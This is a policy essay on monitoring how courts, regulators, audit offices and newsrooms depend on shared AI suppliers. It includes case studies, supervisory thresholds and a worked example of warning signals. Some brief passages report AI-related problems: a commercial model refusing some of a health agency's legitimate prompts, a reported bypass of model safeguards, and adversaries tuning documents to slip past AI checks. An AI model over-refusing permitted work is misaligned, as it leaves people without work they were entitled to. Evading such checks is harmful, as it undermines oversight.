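Both formulas also assume that failures are random. Someone who wants to hide an abuse can revise a document until a commercial chatbot raises no objection to it. If the checks use similar models, that person has found one of the rare documents that get past all of them. Average failure rates from a random test set will then be too low, so the monitor should ask a separate team to search for documents that fool several tools at once.

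The tests measure only the tools, but an institution's decisions also depend on its staff. A reviewer who independently caught 80 percent of the shared errors would reduce the joint failure rate in the example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. *More Agents, More Reliable?* suggests including a reviewer as a separate component with its own probability of failure, though it doesn't evaluate one. Reviewers who read only the tool's summary can't notice what it left out, so they may catch almost none of the shared errors. Estimating the share they catch requires observing how often staff open the original documents and what they find.

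Judges, auditors and reporters in the same country were never fully independent, even before AI. If their error correlation was 0.2, five human checks were equivalent to 2.78 independent ones. If AI raised the correlation to 0.5, the loss would be 1.1 effective checks, while a comparison with perfect independence would put it at 3.3. The monitor can estimate the starting correlation by giving a sample of the test cases to staff from each institution who work without AI and calculating their joint errors in the same way. It should do this while the institutions still have staff who work unaided.

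## What happened when a supplier was cut off or failed

A few real cases show what happens to an institution when a supplier disappears. Test sets can't show this, although they can estimate how often two tools are wrong together. Each case provides dates that can be compared with what a register would have contained the day before the supplier disappeared.

### The American ban on Claude

By early 2026 Claude was well established in the US government. Intelligence and defence agencies had used it since 2024, and in August 2025 GSA agreed to offer it to all three branches. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest account of what followed and draws on the government's internal messages.

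In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic for contract terms that would allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. No American company had received that designation before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

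The department based its case on a four-page memo, which said that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the company had become hostile in the press. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

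Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and two courts reached opposite conclusions. Lin suspended the ban on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that it was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority read the statute's verbs, such as "manipulate" and "deny", as requiring no bad motive (CCIA, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

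Neither case is over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Lin's ruling remained in force after the September decision, though the government was expected to appeal (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). For now, the Defense Department can exclude Anthropic from its own purchases, while civilian agencies can use Claude.

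CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, has an interest in the outcome, but its worry is relevant to anyone keeping a register. If the appeals court is right, a supplier that openly enforces limits in its licence can be treated as a security risk. The register should therefore record contractual restrictions on use as well as notice periods, because a dispute over a restriction can end the supply.

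### Which civilian agencies lost it

Thirteen civilian agencies took steps to comply, most of them within a week. Three of the agencies are regulators that a monitor of accountability institutions would list in their own right.

| Agency | What it did |
|---|---|
| Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Announced that it was ending all use |
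| Securities and Exchange Commission | Told staff to remove Claude so that nobody could see or use it |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a pending request to authorise a Claude model |
| Treasury | Removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of the following week |
| Health and Human Services | Announced that it would disable its enterprise version |
| Veterans Affairs | Suspended access on 3 March |
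| Homeland Security | Told staff to set up firewall blocks |

The others were GSA itself, the Office of Personnel Management, NASA and the departments of State, Energy and Commerce. GSA restored Anthropic's products on 3 April, after Lin's first ruling, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The gap at GSA lasted 35 days. By September Claude was on sale to agencies again, and Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, reported that the $1 offer would run to the end of October.

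The federal inventory would have been a poor guide to what happened. It has 25 entries naming Claude and 102 naming Copilot, which makes Anthropic look like a minor supplier. On 2 March, three days after the President's order, Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Drawing up a register involves the same work, and the department was starting it when Claude was already being withdrawn.

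With the threshold set at zero and no allowance for replacements, the loss count is at most 13 civilian agencies, which is a fair measure of how far the order reached. The count can't be calculated for higher thresholds, because Lin's account doesn't give the share of any task that staff did with Claude. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission probably lost almost nothing, since it turned down a request for a model that staff were not yet allowed to use. One contractor, however, had to switch from Claude to a rival model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration.

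The episode also shows that a register needs a column for who can order an institution to stop using a tool. The columns for ownership, country and outages would not have revealed the risk, because Anthropic and its customers were American, its service was running, and it wanted to go on supplying them. The common cause was the President's authority over the agencies, which included a securities regulator and a nuclear regulator that sometimes have to resist other departments under the President.

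The President can't give such an order to Congress or the courts, but either could buy Claude through GSA, an executive agency. GSA withdrew Anthropic from its platforms and its list of approved contracts, so a congressional office that relied on GSA could have lost access without any order addressed to Congress. The umbrella contract's number, which the register should already hold, identifies the institutions exposed in this way.

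Hegseth's announcement went further, barring any company doing business with the military from all commercial dealings with Anthropic. If that ban had stood, a firm selling Claude-based research software to both the Pentagon and the courts would have had to drop Claude or give up its military work, and the courts' software might have switched to a different model. The department later narrowed the ban to defence contracts, and Lin found that Hegseth had no authority for the wider version. Even so, a dispute between an AI supplier and one customer can affect another institution that buys from the same software vendor.

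### Getting Claude out of military systems

The military had more dependence on Claude to undo. Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, according to *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times. Anthropic's place there was exclusive until xAI reached its own agreement in the last week of February (Fortune (2026)). The Pentagon's four AI agreements of July 2025 had equal ceilings, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 0.25. The index for classified work alone was 1, so a figure for the whole department would have hidden this reliance on one supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo against Anthropic, said afterwards, "We need to have more than one option" (MeriTalk).

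According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes far longer. Security approval also takes longer. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. An official described staff going back to Microsoft Excel to search large data sets, a task Claude had handled. Some users delayed the switch, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same in the hope of a settlement.

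Even a careful register of what tools run on would have missed what their makers built them with. Palantir's Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, used Claude, which a model column would record. But people had also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows, and one source expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of the software. Missing this hardly matters for a court's research product, because finished code keeps working when the programming tool is gone. It does matter where prompts were tuned to one model and behave differently with another.

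The deadline for dropping Anthropic moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. A memo in early March allowed 180 days, until 2 September, and a nearly identical memo dated 2 April restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The second memo no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable risk. Lin's first ruling, a week before the second memo, had left the department free to change suppliers by lawful means.

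The contractors who had to remove Anthropic's products had much less than the full 180 days to do it. The Air Force issued its own order on 21 May, 49 days into the period. Its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July, asking them to report every use of the products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Some contractors had heard earlier, but those that had not got 54 days' notice, including 23 days to find out where they used Claude. Finding out was hard because software firms buy from one another, and a contractor may not know that a product it uses calls on Claude. The register's estimate of how long an institution has to switch should therefore exclude the time a notice takes to pass down through vendors and departments.

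In September, officials expected to have all classified work moved off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, 220 days after the ban, the BBC reported that the Defense Department had stopped using the company's products, according to 정 (2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). The Korean article puts the delay at about two months, but 5 October is 39 days after the original deadline.

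Seven months is much less than the 12 to 18 that Saunders estimated. He may have overestimated, the department may have moved work to rivals that already had approval, or some of the work may have stopped. The removal date doesn't show which of these happened, though they would affect people who depended on the work very differently. Even while the first deadlines were running in April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was starting to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Lin cited this as a sign that the security worry was not genuine.

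### Limits on foreign access to new models

The second case was shorter, and press accounts often overstated it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The rule reportedly covered even foreign nationals working at Anthropic (Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty*). The government's stated reason was a newly discovered way to bypass the models' safeguards (Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone (University of Surrey).

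The order ended after 18 days, on 30 June, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3*. The University of Surrey gives 1 July, which may be the day access returned. Information Matters also describes the order as switching "Claude off worldwide", but it applied to only two models. Mythos 5 had been out for only days, and Anthropic had limited it to about 50 organisations, so few courts or newspapers can have come to depend on it.

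The general release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was delayed. The model went first to a couple of dozen partners that the US government had vetted one by one, and the Commerce Department cleared it for general release on 9 July, after twelve days (Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026)). A British institution without GPT-5.6 lost no existing work, but it had to wait for a tool that some American organisations already had.

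Britain had asked for an exemption from the Anthropic order and been refused (The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). The same article reports that some export specialists doubted whether Commerce could lawfully apply export rules to a model that users reach remotely. On 7 July the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Science Diplomacy*, which used both episodes as evidence. It warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for AI access (Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026)) and called for an "over-arching plan" for technological sovereignty (Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026)).

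The committee is right that the US government can act without consulting its allies, but the episodes are weaker evidence of lasting harm. The Anthropic order ended before the report came out, and the OpenAI limit ended two days after. Both applied only to the newest models, so an institution could have kept working if an older model did the job nearly as well.

The most useful lesson for a monitor is that a replacement can be blocked at the same time as the original model. The two limits overlapped for about three days at the end of June, and anyone who planned to switch to OpenAI's model if they lost Anthropic's newest one would have found the same department blocking both. The loss count would have shown this if grouped by country, but not if grouped by company. The version in the model column also matters, because listing only "Claude" would have counted everyone using an older version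 as affected.

Country data would have misled an American monitor in the opposite direction, by suggesting that an export rule would not affect a court in Ohio. American users lost both models too, because the company had no quick way to tell which users were foreign.

### The International Criminal Court's email

The third case involved no AI. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled the email address of Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the US government imposed sanctions on him. *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*, as reproduced by De Martin (2025), attributes this to court staff and adds that Khan's British bank accounts were blocked. Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

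Microsoft denied the allegation and said that nothing prevents it from serving the court (TechSpot). It has also said that it was in contact with the court from February 2025, throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. In both versions, Khan lost the account and the court as a whole kept its service. They differ on who decided to disconnect him.

By November 2025 the International Criminal Court had confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package run by a German public body. Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (2025) reports that the change covers about 1,800 workstations. The court gave no timetable (Particle's *International Criminal Court to Replace Microsoft Office With European Open-Source Suite OpenDesk*). One person could switch mail services by opening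 an account, but the court took around six months to choose and announce a replacement, and then still had to install it.

A register would have listed Microsoft as the vendor, the United States as the country and the email service as "supporting", since email is not itself an accountability task. All of that was public knowledge. But the loss count would have been zero, because only one account out of many stopped, that of the person who brings the court's cases. A pressure campaign aimed at a few people may therefore never reach a threshold set for whole institutions. The register could list the few posts, such as chief prosecutor, auditor general or editor, whose loss of a tool would hold up everyone else's work, and record a separate fallback for each.

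Changing software also leaves other exposure in place. Khan's bank accounts had nothing to do with Microsoft.

### Outages in the same week, and faults in a model

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, separate technology failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies found no evidence that the failures were linked or caused by a cyberattack. The only indirect connection was a rush to patch software flaws that AI had found. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to that rush.

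A cluster like this can arise by chance. Suppose 100 large organisations each have one newsworthy outage a year, at unrelated times. An average week would have 1.9 outages, and about two weeks a year would have five or more. A monitor should call several outages a joint failure only if it can identify a shared entry in the register, such as the same vendor, cloud or patch, and confirm that this shared element caused them. By that test the week as a whole does not count, but the Microsoft 365 failure might, if it interrupted accountability work in several institutions that use the service.

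A fault in a model is harder to trace than an outage. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, whose safeguards apply to everyone, while defence agencies had a version made for government. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. Lin saw no sign that anyone had introduced the limits through malice or negligence. Nothing about the cause was specific to the agency, so a reporter or parliamentary researcher asking the same model about a dangerous disease could have received the same refusal.

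Staff who would notice a refusal may not notice a false answer introduced by a model update. Laboratory tests suggest that even institutions using different models may receive the same false answer. A monitor could look for such cases by taking the date of a model change from the vendor's release notes, then comparing amended judgments, revised audit findings and newspaper corrections across the institutions that use the model. If several of them made more corrections on similar points in the weeks after the change, that would be a reason to rerun the old test cases on the new version.

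### How long switching took

The dates allow a rough comparison if we distinguish between how long it took to remove a supplier, how long users waited for it to come back, and how long an institution needed to choose another.

| Event | Dates | Days | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury drops Claude | 27 February to about 6 March 2026 | 7 | Removal |
| GSA restores Claude for civilian agencies | 27 February to 3 April 2026 | 35 | Wait for return |
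| Defense Department stops using Anthropic | 27 February to about 5 October 2026 | 220 | Removal |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 switched off | 12 to 30 June 2026 | 18 | Wait for return |
| GPT-5.6 held back from general release | About 27 June to 9 July 2026 | 12 | Wait for first access |
| International Criminal Court picks new office software | May to about November 2025 | About 180 | Choice, before installation |

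The most important figure for a register is how long a task took to return to its usual standard with a substitute, and none of these figures measures that. The Treasury's seven days show how fast a department can delete a tool, and would be the same whether or not its staff had a good substitute ready. Civilian agencies had effectively no notice, so only work with the top substitutability score was safe from interruption.

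An institution's recovery can be measured from its output. Suppose a regulator closes 400 complaints a week, drops to 300 when it loses its AI tool, and climbs steadily back to 400 over ten weeks. The shortfall is half of 100 × 10, or 500 complaints, which is a week and a quarter of normal work. Reporting both the shortfall and the recovery time avoids treating a long, slight dip as worse than a short collapse. A sample of the closed complaints also needs a quality check, since staff under pressure may close complaints faster by reading less of each.

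The spring ban offers an unusual chance to collect such figures after the fact, because agencies lost the same tool at nearly the same time, for reasons unrelated to how busy they were. An inspector general could compare offices that had used Claude heavily with similar offices in the same agency that hadn't. If output fell by 10 percent in the heavy-use offices during the 35 days and by 3 percent in the others, the loss of the tool probably accounts for about 7 percentage points. Staff who kept using it through personal accounts would make the effect look smaller than it was, so the inspector general should also check network logs from those weeks.

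## Setting warning levels and running the monitor

An index value works as a warning only if someone has set a threshold beforehand. Financial supervisors have already had to set thresholds for technology suppliers.

### What financial supervisors do

| | Who reports, and what | What triggers action | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Financial firms list their technology contracts in registers | Numerical tests, then supervisors' judgement | Direct oversight of the supplier |
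| United Kingdom | Regulators gather evidence and recommend suppliers | The Treasury's judgement that a failure could threaten financial stability or confidence | Joint oversight by three regulators |
| Financial Stability Board | National authorities collect data, mostly by surveying firms | No level set | Non-binding advice to authorities |

The European system operates under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Three supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, collect the registers and apply the European Commission's criteria. A supplier goes forward to closer examination only if it passes all of these tests:

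1. It supports critical or important work at 10 percent or more of the firms in some category, such as insurers, and those firms hold 10 percent or more of the category's assets.
2. Its customers include banks whose failure would endanger the system (one of global importance, or three of national importance) and other systemically important firms, such as a clearing house.
3. For at least 10 percent of the firms in a category, no other supplier has the capacity to take over, or moving would be very difficult.

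A supplier that every bank uses but any bank could easily replace would therefore fail the third test. Supervisors then judge how badly an interruption would affect firms, and whether critical suppliers rely on the same subcontractors. Suppliers can object in writing before the decision is final, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The authorities published their first list, naming 19 suppliers, on 18 November 2025, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025).

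The 10 percent level would not work for accountability institutions. A country usually has one supreme audit office, so any supplier it depends on reaches 100 percent of the category. The asset test would not carry over well either, because a watchdog's budget is a poor guide to its importance. The test for important customers would work better. A monitor could list the few institutions that have no equivalent and examine every supplier that any of them depends on.

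Britain uses judgement instead of percentages to decide which suppliers to designate. Parliament created the regime in 2023, and HM Treasury (2024) expects to take about six months over each recommendation from the regulators. The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (UK government, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). By 17 November the Treasury had added five more suppliers, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Regulators can require a designated supplier to rehearse failures and to report incidents to them and to affected firms (Compare the Cloud, *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*).

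Both regimes started with general technology suppliers. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked for the major AI providers to be added by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. European officials now expect specialist AI developers to come under direct supervision too (Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026)).

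Neither process is quick enough to serve as an early warning. The European authorities may use register data from the previous December, and the British process takes half a year, whereas some American agencies lost access to Claude within a week. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that European control over cloud providers could also be limited, even where the DORA list includes their EU subsidiaries. A Dublin subsidiary with excellent recovery plans can still lose a model because of an order to its American parent.

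Financial firms have a duty to report serious incidents that courts and newspapers lack. Third parties caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual DORA report (Walker, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, 2026). Among cyber incidents at euro area banks, the share was about one in five (EconoTimes, *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*, 2026). Supervisors can use such records to check whether the suppliers they listed are the ones that later fail. An accountability monitor would have to ask its institutions for the same reports.

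The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, deals with AI most directly. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) suggests indicators for criticality, concentration, substitutability and systemic importance, including the number of critical services that depend on one provider, exposure to particular countries, and the cost and time of switching. These closely match the columns of a dependence register, but the Board attaches no warning level to any of them.

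The Board's survey of authorities, which drew 28 responses, shows that even well-funded supervisors are far from regular monitoring. Fewer than half collected data on AI every year, and none did so more often. The Board found little evidence that anyone was examining substitutability in depth. Firms also disagreed about whether a model they had bought and modified was external or their own. One authority credited its very high response rate to its simple questions, which is a good argument for a short annual form.

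Partial data on providers' shares can show that concentration rose even when the HHI can't be calculated exactly. The Board cites British surveys in which the three leading model providers accounted for 18 percent of the providers that firms named in 2022 and 44 percent in 2024. No other provider can have a larger share than the third, so the HHI was at most 600 in 2022. It was at least 645 in 2024, the value if the three leaders had equal shares and all the others had tiny ones. If the two surveys covered comparable firms, concentration rose.

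### Why merger thresholds don't transfer

The best-known warning levels for the HHI come from American merger control. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, officials presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm over 30 percent of the market. The companies can rebut the presumption with evidence.

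These levels are policy choices, and officials have changed them before. They first used 1,800 and 100 in 1982, raised them to 2,500 and 200 in 2010 (Congressional Research Service, 2024), and returned to the original figures in 2023. The second Trump administration kept the 2023 guidelines (Global Legal Post), and in February 2025 Federal Trade Commission chairman Ferguson told staff that they remained the framework for reviewing mergers.

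The presumption concerns the risks that merging firms stop competing and that the remaining firms find it easier to coordinate. Both mainly affect prices and terms. Joint failure depends on who uses which supplier, which the index doesn't measure, so for a small group of checks the 1,800 line can flag the safer arrangement. Five checks with five separate suppliers score 2,000, above the line. If all five divide their work equally among the same six suppliers, they score 1,667, below the line, even though a failure at any one supplier would then affect all five.

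The 100-point test has a similar flaw, because whether it triggers a warning depends largely on the number of institutions in the group. When firms with shares of a and b percent merge, the index rises by 2ab. If one of five checks with separate suppliers moves to another's supplier, the index rises by 2 × 20 × 20, or 800 points. If one of fifty newspapers switches from its own supplier to one that already serves five of the others, the index rises by only 2 × 2 × 10, or 40 points.

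The structure of the American rule is still worth copying. It tests both a level and a change, so it can distinguish a long-standing condition from a sudden shift. Crossing the threshold also creates a presumption that others can rebut, which suits a monitor working with incomplete data.

### Four signals

A monitor with too many signals will raise false alarms. If it tracks four signals for each of six tasks, and each signal independently has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 71 percent. Four signals are probably enough.

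| Signal | How to measure it | Level that justifies a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap at the model layer | Mean overlap between institutions on one task | Above a ceiling based on tolerable joint errors |
| Single-supplier loss count | Institutions that would lose over a quarter of the task without one supplier | More than half the group |
| Falling substitutability | Scores from a rehearsal at each institution | Two or more institutions drop below 2 in the same year |
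| Loss of unaided staff | People who complete a sample task without AI, to the usual standard | Fewer than the minimum workload requires |

The ceiling for overlap can come from the joint error tests. Let e be the rate at which two institutions both miss a serious case when they use the same model, c the rate when they use different models, and T the highest joint rate that the panel will accept. Then

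overlap ceiling = (T − c) / (e − c)

Suppose e is 2.4 percent, c is 0.4 percent and T is 0.8 percent. The ceiling is (T − c)/(e − c) = 0.4/2.0 = 0.2. A sensible T is the joint miss rate of staff who work without AI, since the monitor is meant to detect whether AI has made the checks worse as a group. If T is lower than c, the ceiling is negative, so no choice of suppliers will meet the standard and the institutions need people to catch what the tools miss.

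Setting the warning level for the loss count at a majority of the checks is a judgement about how many a country can do without at once. Someone who thinks two weakened checks are too many can choose a lower level, provided they do so before seeing the results.

The substitutability warning requires two falls in one year because a single fall usually has a local cause, such as a cancelled licence. Several falls at once suggest a shared cause, such as a vendor buying its main rival or starting to bundle its assistant with software that everybody already has.

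For the fourth signal, each institution calculates how many staff it needs who can work unaided. If an audit office must review at least 200 files during the longest tolerable wait, and an auditor without AI can review ten in that time, the office needs 20 auditors who can work without AI. A drop from 26 to 18 would be a warning even if every supplier were running perfectly. Staff who can work unaided also find errors in the tools' answers, so this signal is relevant to shared mistakes as well as outages.

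Any published measure can be gamed. An institution could buy fifty licences from a second supplier, leave them unused and report that it had diversified. It could also buy a second product that runs on the same model. The proposed signals are somewhat resistant to both tactics, because unused licences don't change how much work each supplier's tools do, and a second product on the same model doesn't reduce overlap at the model layer. Substitutability is the easiest signal to game, so its score should come from a rehearsal in which the institution works for a day without its main tool, on a date the monitor picks.

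Institutions may also stop reporting, so the rule for missing data must not let them benefit from it. The monitor should calculate the lowest and highest value each signal could have, given the missing data. A signal is on if its lowest possible value passes the warning level and off if its highest doesn't. Otherwise it is undecided, and whoever runs the monitor asks the institution whose missing data could settle it. An institution that hides its supplier therefore widens the range of possible values and attracts questions.

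### One group, two years

In this example, five institutions search large sets of documents for evidence of fraud. Each uses one developer's model, and the regulator doesn't know which model its product runs on. This year the legislature's vendor replaced developer B's model with developer A's.

| Institution | Developer last year | Developer this year | Loss without it, last year | Loss without it, this year |
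|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | A | A | 20% | 30% |
| Legislature | B | A | 20% | 40% |
| Regulator | Unknown | Unknown | 30% | 30% |
| Audit office | C | C | 15% | 15% |
| Newspaper | A | A | 8% | 8% |

The court's loss rose because it moved more of its searching to the tool, from 40 to 60 percent of the task, and could still replace only half of the tool's work. The legislature still uses its tool for half the task, but it has lost staff who could replace it. Last year six analysts could each have covered a tenth of the tool's work by hand. Four have since left, so the loss rose from 20 percent (50 × 0.4) to 40 percent (50 × 0.8).

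There are ten pairs of institutions. Last year the court and the newspaper both used models from A, so overlap was at least 0.1. If the regulator's model also came from A, three pairs shared a developer and overlap was 0.3. This year the court, legislature and newspaper all use A, so three pairs share a developer and overlap is at least 0.3. If the regulator uses A too, six pairs share a developer and overlap is 0.6.

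The ranges, 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.6, meet at 0.3, so on their own they do not prove that overlap rose. But the regulator has kept the same product, and its vendor confirms that the model hasn't changed, although it won't name the developer. The unnamed developer is therefore the same in both years, and overlap rose by at least 0.1 whichever developer it is. The rise was from 0.3 to 0.6 if the developer is A, from 0.2 to 0.3 if it is B, from 0.2 to 0.4 if it is C, and from 0.1 to 0.3 if it is any other.

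Last year's overlap signal was open because the overlap would have exceeded the ceiling of 0.2 only if A was the regulator's developer. This year the lowest possible value is 0.3, so the signal is on. On cases where two institutions both use their tools, an average pair now misses at least 0.3 × 2.4 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 1.0 percent, against a tolerance of 0.8 percent. These rates come from uncertain test results, so whoever runs the monitor should also try lower ones. The warning would stay on at any shared-model rate above about 1.75 percent.

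The signal from the loss count for A, by contrast, is open, because the count is two or three and the warning level is three. Without A, the court and the legislature would each lose over a quarter of the task this year, and the regulator might too. Last year, only the regulator might have lost that much.

The monitor should therefore issue a warning about shared errors but not, for now, about loss of supply. It should also tell the legislature that two analysts are too few if the minimum is, say, five. To settle the remaining question, the monitor needs to know only who developed the regulator's model, and it can give the vendor 30 days to answer. If the vendor refuses, the monitor should publish the count as "two or three" and say which fact is missing. It should not treat this uncertain count as a warning, which would penalize the other institutions for the vendor's silence, or omit it,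 which would reward the vendor.

### What a warning asks for, and what it reveals

The obvious response to a shared-error warning is to move one institution to a different model, but that model may be worse. Suppose the court and the audit office use the same model and so miss the same 10 percent of irregular payments. The audit office then switches to a rival that misses 12 percent, and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.4. The audit office now misses a fifth more irregular payments than before, but the share that both institutions miss falls from 10 to about 5 percent. An auditor-general judged only on the audit office's performance would refuse the switch, so the funding and credit for it have to come from somebody responsible for the whole group.

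Using more suppliers has other drawbacks. The Financial Stability Board warns that firms with too many providers can end up with systems too complex to manage well. Giving every institution a full second supplier would often be wasteful. It may be enough for one institution to run a different model on a random tenth of its files, and for all of them to keep some staff in practice at working without AI. Either measure costs less than replacing the main tool, and keeping staff in practice helps against errors from any supplier.

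Publishing a warning raises a different objection, since a map of dependence could help an attacker choose a target. The UK government made a similar argument when it refused a request for continuity plans. The argument is weak for the supplier names in the register, which contracts and press releases often disclose already. It is stronger for entries that would tell an attacker much more, such as the longest tolerable wait, the name of the untested fallback, or the fact that only two analysts can do the work by hand.

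Financial supervisors publish the names of critical suppliers but not the registers. An accountability monitor could do the same by publishing the supplier, the layer, the loss count and the range for overlap, and sending the register's rows only to the institutions concerned. In a group of five, readers could guess which institutions are behind a count of two, so public figures should cover larger groups where possible. The monitor could also give institutions three months to fix a weakness before publishing it.

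Complete secrecy would be worse than some exposure. If only ministers saw the register, they would know which watchdog would be hurt most by losing its supplier, and nobody outside government could object when that supplier's contract came up for cancellation.

A supplier may also complain that a warning damages its reputation. Britain's minister for the City, Rachel Blake, addressed this in a letter to Parliament, excerpted in Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). She wrote that designating a supplier as a critical third party implies no judgement on the quality, security or reliability of its services. A monitor should print a similar sentence with every warning, because the best model on the market is the one most likely to cause overlap. Suppliers should also have a chance to correct the facts before a warning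 is published, as they do under the European rules.

### Who could run it

In Britain, the Treasury decides which suppliers to the financial sector are critical. A similar arrangement would be a mistake for this monitor, because a minister would be deciding whether the bodies that scrutinise ministers had become too dependent on the same AI suppliers. The realistic candidates to run the monitor are all on the register themselves or close to someone who is.

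| Body | Access | Threat to its independence |
|---|---|---|
| Audit office | Legal right to see departments' records, but seldom those of courts or the press | It would be grading its own dependence |
| Parliamentary committee | Can call ministers, officials and companies to give evidence | The governing party may hold a majority |
| University | Whatever institutions volunteer | Funding from AI companies |
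| Press body | Newsrooms' trust | Members' licensing income from AI companies |

An audit office has the best access to government and the right skills, but a judge could reasonably refuse to show it a court's records. Committees can draw public attention and demand replies. The British government, for example, has two months to answer each report from the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. But a committee can't analyse records that nobody keeps, as the Commons committee found when it looked at public spending on digital technology. Universities can keep working through a change of government, but they can't compel anyone to answer. The survey of American federal judges got replies from 22 percent.

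No single body has both the access and the independence, so it makes sense to split the job. The judges' governing body would collect entries from the courts, a press council would collect them from newsrooms, and the audit office would collect them from departments and regulators. A university would combine the shares and calculate the signals, but would not receive the fallback plans. The audit office would check the arithmetic, except for its own row, which a foreign audit office could review. A parliamentary committee would receive the warnings and call the institutions and vendors to explain what they had done. The university's funding is the weak point, and a fixed grant from parliament's own budget for five or more years would be safer than annual money from a ministry or a gift from a developer.

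Whoever runs the monitor will be tempted to use AI. The Financial Stability Board encourages authorities to explore this, and the largest existing map of the AI supply chain relied on a language model to read its documents. Using a model is reasonable when there are thousands of contracts to read, but if the monitor uses A's model and that model misses certain kinds of contract, the monitor will have the same blind spot as the institutions it is supposed to warn. It may also be unable to work when A's service fails.

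The monitor therefore needs its own row in the register. Models from two developers can each extract the supplier names, and a person can settle any disagreements. Both models may still miss the same entries, so staff should also read a random sample of documents themselves. If they read 200 and find nothing that the models missed, the true rate of missed documents is probably below 1.5 percent. A spreadsheet is enough to calculate the signals, and staff should be able to recalculate them and write the warning with every AI tool switched off.
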